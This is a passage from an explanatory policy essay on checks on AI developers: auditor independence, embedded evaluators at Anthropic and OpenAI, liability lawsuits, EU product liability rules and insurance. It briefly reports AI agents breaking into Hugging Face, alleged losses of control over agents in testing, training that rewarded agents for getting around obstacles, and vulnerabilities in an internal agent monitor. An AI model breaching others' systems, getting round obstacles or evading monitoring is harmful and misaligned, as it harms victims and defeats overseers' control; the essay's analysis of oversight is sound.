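Re-checking is also less likely to catch a dishonest auditor when there are few audits. Suppose a regulator re-checks a random 10% of audit reports. An auditor who falsifies 20 reports has an 88% chance of being caught, but one who falsifies two reports about frontier models has only a 19% chance. With so few frontier developers, a regulator would have to re-check most of the reports to have a similar chance of catching the second auditor.

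### When checkers compete for clients

In Hadfield and Clark's design, the AI company still chooses and pays its regulator, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment removed. A company might look for the most competent regulator or the most lenient one.

Car inspections in New York State work similarly. The state sets the emissions limits and licenses private garages to do the tests, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state could revoke a garage's licence, but that threat evidently didn't remove the temptation to be lenient.

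Hadfield and Clark would have the government judge private regulators by results and revoke the licence of any whose clients had too many accidents. That could work for driverless taxis, but if a disaster might happen only once in 20 years, a lenient regulator could collect fees for most of that time before anyone could prove it was lenient. The Ohio bill has a related weakness. If approval from any licensed verifier helps a developer in court, the developer has a reason to pick the most lenient one.

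Hadfield and Freedman cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under government supervision. Those firms can't choose among several such authorities, so the example is better evidence for public supervision of private regulators than for competition between them.

### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, delegates part of its safety reviews to manufacturers' own staff. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it chose and paid the employees who did this work on the FAA's behalf. Delegation means the FAA doesn't have to hire enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. People give much the same reason for using private AI evaluators.

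The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two, and it could activate again after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing first described to the FAA a version of MCAS that worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but didn't update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. Some FAA engineers knew about the change, but the officials responsible for pilot training didn't, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction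 within about four seconds. The company didn't tell the FAA that one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air jet repeatedly until the plane crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nobody had told the pilots the system existed. That December, the FAA estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

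The delegated reviewers were under pressure from their employer. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. But the FAA also made serious mistakes. It knew too little about MCAS to question Boeing's account, and after the first crash it didn't ground the aircraft despite having its own estimate of the danger.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who does this work, and manufacturers may not interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. Before delegating the review of a critical new design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. But an expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against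 the reviewers, for example through their pay.

The FAA took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the two alternating weeks. Boeing kept much of its delegated design work throughout, and the FAA renewed the company's broader authorisation for three years from June 2025.

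### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested an AI model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

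Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. That is more than 13 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, much as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself considers this a poor arrangement and would prefer pooled or government funding.

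In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it also decides what falls into those categories.

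METR's first report under this kind of access shows how much that last power matters. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

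Readers can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason, and METR could at least tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing. Redactions were much less of a problem in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that, apart from a few stated exceptions, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

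Anthropic also controlled the scope of the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check could have tested whether Anthropic devotes as much computing power to safety as its public statements suggest. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

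METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free model usage, which it used mostly for data analysis. But an evaluator can also depend on a company for access, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The more important criticism is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank, but those examiners represent a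 public regulator and the bank can't dismiss them.

METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) found in May that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company assessing its own models might easily leave such a finding out.

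### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

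Transluce published unusually detailed terms for its review of OpenAI's testing. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI covers the computing costs but isn't paying Transluce. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee involved and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report any requests that OpenAI refuses.

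OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public or Hugging Face.

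Apollo Research has more time and a broader task. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. They will examine training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of the models. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

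Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence for it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But if the only source were an engineer who had watched colleagues dismiss an alarm, and OpenAI refused to confirm the account, it would stay private.

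METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This run is useful to examine because OpenAI suspects that its training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, which may well improve safety without giving the public much of a check.

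Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but doesn't think it meets Altman's pledge. Limited access can still reveal problems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents until 21 July and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

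### What the new evaluators lack

The table compares the two best-documented arrangements with Gujarat and Boeing.

| | Gujarat experiment | Boeing, before the reforms | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker | Researchers, at random | Boeing | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who paid the checker | A central fund | Boeing | Not Anthropic, apart from free tokens | Not OpenAI, apart from computing and workspace |
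| Who else saw the evidence | Independent staff repeated some measurements | The FAA, but with important gaps | The public, without most of the key evidence | The board committee in full, the public in part |
| Who could act on a bad finding | The state regulator | The FAA | Mainly Anthropic | Mainly OpenAI |

METR and Transluce are in a better position than Boeing's reviewers because they aren't employed by the companies they evaluate, and they can publish their findings. Accenture's position is weaker because Anthropic pays it, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators narrower publication rights than it gives METR. Honest audits were useful in Gujarat because a regulator received the results and could close the plant. None of these evaluators reports to a regulator with that power. In Europe, the AI Office could do part of this, since it can already demand documents and restrict a model.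 It could ask for the unredacted version of an evaluator's report, but it would need staff who could understand it.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests only a model can miss how it behaves with the software that turns it into an agent, and testing the whole agent is expensive. Randomly assigning evaluators to companies would also be difficult, because few organisations can do this work. METR has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so moving it from one company to another wouldn't make it independent of the industry.

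Central funding would be easier to arrange. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of five developers that each took in $10 billion a year would raise $50 million, more than three times the budget of the US testing centre. A public body could use the money to pay evaluators on multi-year contracts that no single company could cancel. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how public authorities might fund these evaluators and protect their access and independence. Developers will probably find it hardest to accept that they can't withdraw access after a bad report.

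## What do courts and insurers add after harm occurs?

An evaluator can publish an unfavorable finding about a company, but only a court can make the company pay for the damage its system does. A company that expects to pay has a reason to limit its system's autonomy even if no regulator requires it to.

In the earlier model, a company that paid for all the harm chose the level of autonomy that was best for society. A court would only have to measure the harm that occurred. But if victims recovered only half of their losses on average, the company would return to full autonomy.

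### Negligence and strict liability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and the victim normally has to prove that failure. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, however careful the maker was.

Suppose a property manager uses an AI agent to sort tenants' repair requests. A tenant writes that the kitchen smells of bad drains, and the agent books a plumber for the following week. The smell is leaking gas, which explodes and injures a neighbour. The developer had warned customers that the agent sometimes missed emergencies. The property manager, as the deployer, had switched off human review of requests that the agent rated as routine. The tenant had ignored a notice to phone the gas company about any strange smell. The developer, the property manager and the tenant could each have prevented the accident,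 and each can blame the other two.

Courts sometimes decide what care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose human review would have cost the manager $20,000 a year and prevented a 1-in-500 annual chance of a $15 million explosion. The expected harm was $30,000 a year, so switching off the review was probably negligent. If the chance was only 1 in 1,000, the expected harm was $15,000 and the manager might owe nothing. Nobody has reliable probabilities for a new agent, so two juries could easily disagree.

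Under strict liability, the neighbour wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but would still have to prove that the agent was defective. American courts often call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so the two sides would still dispute much of what they would dispute in a negligence case. Courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app. The property manager didn't sell the agent, so the neighbour would still have to prove that the manager was negligent.

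Negligence also requires the court to know roughly where the limit should be. If a court wrongly accepted a = 0.8 as reasonable, the company in the model could choose that level and pay nothing, and society's net gain would fall from 25 to 16. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm at every level, so the court doesn't need to know which level is best.

### The Benavides verdict

The largest American verdict so far over a partly automated car shows how a jury can divide the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Claims Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped a phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

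Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but it needs an attentive driver. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the whole harm | $129 million |
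| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, from Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

Punitive damages would raise Tesla's payment from a third of the harm to about 1.9 times the harm. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that damages should exceed the harm when a company often avoids paying. A company that pays in one case out of three, for example, should pay three times the harm in that case. By that reasoning, Tesla's total would be about right if the company avoided paying in nearly half of similar cases. But juries don't calculate punitive damages this way, and nobody knows how often Tesla avoids paying.

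In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had argued, among other things, that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot misled the jury, but Electrek (2026) reports that Bloom found nothing new in its arguments. The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists it as pending. The Chamber and other business groups told the court that the verdict would create a duty to install non-standard safety features.

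The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. The three officials argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is also suing OpenAI.

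The Benavides jury assigned 67% of the blame for a Tesla crash to the driver. A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, so its operator might have to pay the full compensation for a similar crash. That gives the operator a stronger reason to be careful than Tesla had. But the Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a software company can release many new versions in that time.

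### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several of the 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT's conversations with users, and others concern agents that broke into other organisations' computers. The table's middle column contains allegations, not findings.

| Plaintiff | Main allegations | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June | ChatGPT is dangerous, and OpenAI and Sam Altman misrepresented its safety | Damages, surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation |
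| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, September | OpenAI broke California's computer crime law through its agents' attack on Hugging Face | An injunction, but no damages |
| Eight states, October | ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages suicide and violence | Penalties and court-ordered safeguards |
| California, November | OpenAI endangered the public by testing models carelessly, and misled people about it | An injunction, surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation |

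In its lawsuit against OpenAI and its CEO, Florida claims both negligence and strict liability, so it could win on strict liability even if it can't prove that OpenAI was careless (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, but the judge decided only which court should hear it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

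Foreseeability is central to California's case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The warnings OpenAI described in its August report could help the state.

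OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. The first argument might help OpenAI show that it followed normal practice, but a court can still find that practice careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for lacking working radios, although few tugs had them. California is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition rather than negligence, so that precedent is only an analogy.

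LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI tests a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", a phrase that *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes from the statute. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including that someone acted "knowingly", as the computer crime law requires. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's staff of actual knowledge or "willful blindness". LASST must also show that it was injured itself, and for this it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

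A nonprofit is making this argument partly because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, hadn't sued. A victim may have business reasons not to sue a powerful company in its own industry. In that case, liability puts no pressure on the company unless someone else can bring the case.

### What a court can order besides damages

A court can order a company to stop doing something, give up profits or repair a continuing danger. The size of a civil penalty depends heavily on how the judge counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if California's judge counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted one for each of a million misled users.

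Florida's request is much more drastic. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. In its motion, the state argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

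*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. But OpenAI wants rules for the whole industry, and a court order against it would leave its competitors free to continue. To get a temporary injunction, Florida must show that it will probably win the case and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. A judge who granted the injunction would have to decide, without a regulator's technical staff, which safeguards were good enough and who was independent enough to check them.

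Lawsuits can also change a product through a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state. The Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

Courts can also force companies to disclose information. California alleges that when it subpoenaed OpenAI in September, the company sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over evidence and punish it for refusing. Lawsuits also give victims a reason to look for evidence themselves. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it couldn't find some important crash data, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

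### Europe's new product liability rules

For products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules written in 1985. EU countries must write it into their own laws.

Under the directive, software, including AI, is a product, so its maker is strictly liable for harm from a defect. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A maker can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale, for example because of a bad update or a missing security fix.

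The directive also helps victims who can't examine how an AI system works. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or its link to the harm is likely. In both cases, the company can try to prove otherwise. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The defence could become important for companies whose agents behave in ways that surprise even experts.

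In the gas example, the injured neighbour could claim against the agent's developer and, if the underlying model was defective, against the company that supplied it. The neighbour couldn't normally use the directive against the property manager, who didn't make or substantially modify the agent. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it wouldn't help Wagman's family with their badly booked holiday or a person whom software wrongly denied benefits.

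A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps by making negligence claims against developers and deployers easier to prove, including claims about discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of these harms therefore still depend mostly on national laws, which differ between countries. The delay to the AI Act also weakens the new Product Liability Directive. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, but most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

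### What insurers cover

Ordinary business insurance may cover an AI accident because nobody thought to exclude it, but some insurers are now adding exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader one, which excludes almost any use of AI from policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them.

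Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has insured companies against underperforming models since 2018. Armilla, which sells policies through Lloyd's of London, tests a model first, then pays for certain losses if performance falls well below the tested level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, has agents audited against its own safety standard before it arranges insurance for them. An insurer has one advantage over an auditor paid by the company it audits, because the insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous agent.

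Insurers could limit autonomy by charging more for riskier agents. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The insurer must charge at least $20,000 a year to break even. If requiring approval for irreversible actions halves the risk, the insurer can charge $10,000 less, and a deployer that can provide those approvals for $6,000 will do so. But if the insurer charges everyone the same price, insurance makes careless companies even less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents.

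Insurers can price driverless cars fairly well. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, where human drivers would be expected to have 78 and 26. Software agents have no comparable claims record. Insurers have a mixed record of reducing other risks. Cyber insurers began demanding better login security after heavy ransomware losses around 2020, but the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do little to make their customers safer, because monitoring costs money and strict terms can drive customers away.

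### Losses too large to insure

Insurers worry most about many customers having the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 of the agents in the last example. If their failures are independent, it can expect about two losses a year, or $2 million, which the premiums cover. If all 100 agents run on the same model and a single flaw makes them fail together, the average loss is still $2 million a year, but the insurer faces a 2% chance each year of losing $100 million.

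Software has already failed on this scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%.

Even the leading developers may have little insurance compared with the claims they could face. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

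American nuclear companies share such losses. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner has to contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Five AI developers would have to promise more than $3 billion each to match that. A shared fund would give them a financial reason to watch one another, but it wouldn't cover the worst disasters people worry about.

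Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If the carelessness behind a minor break-in also had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the company would pay an extra $10 million. Courts would struggle to estimate that probability. A strict limit on punitive damages, like the one the three attorneys general want in the Tesla case, would also defeat the plan. Under such a limit, a court could add at most $600,000 if the break-in caused $200,000 of damage.
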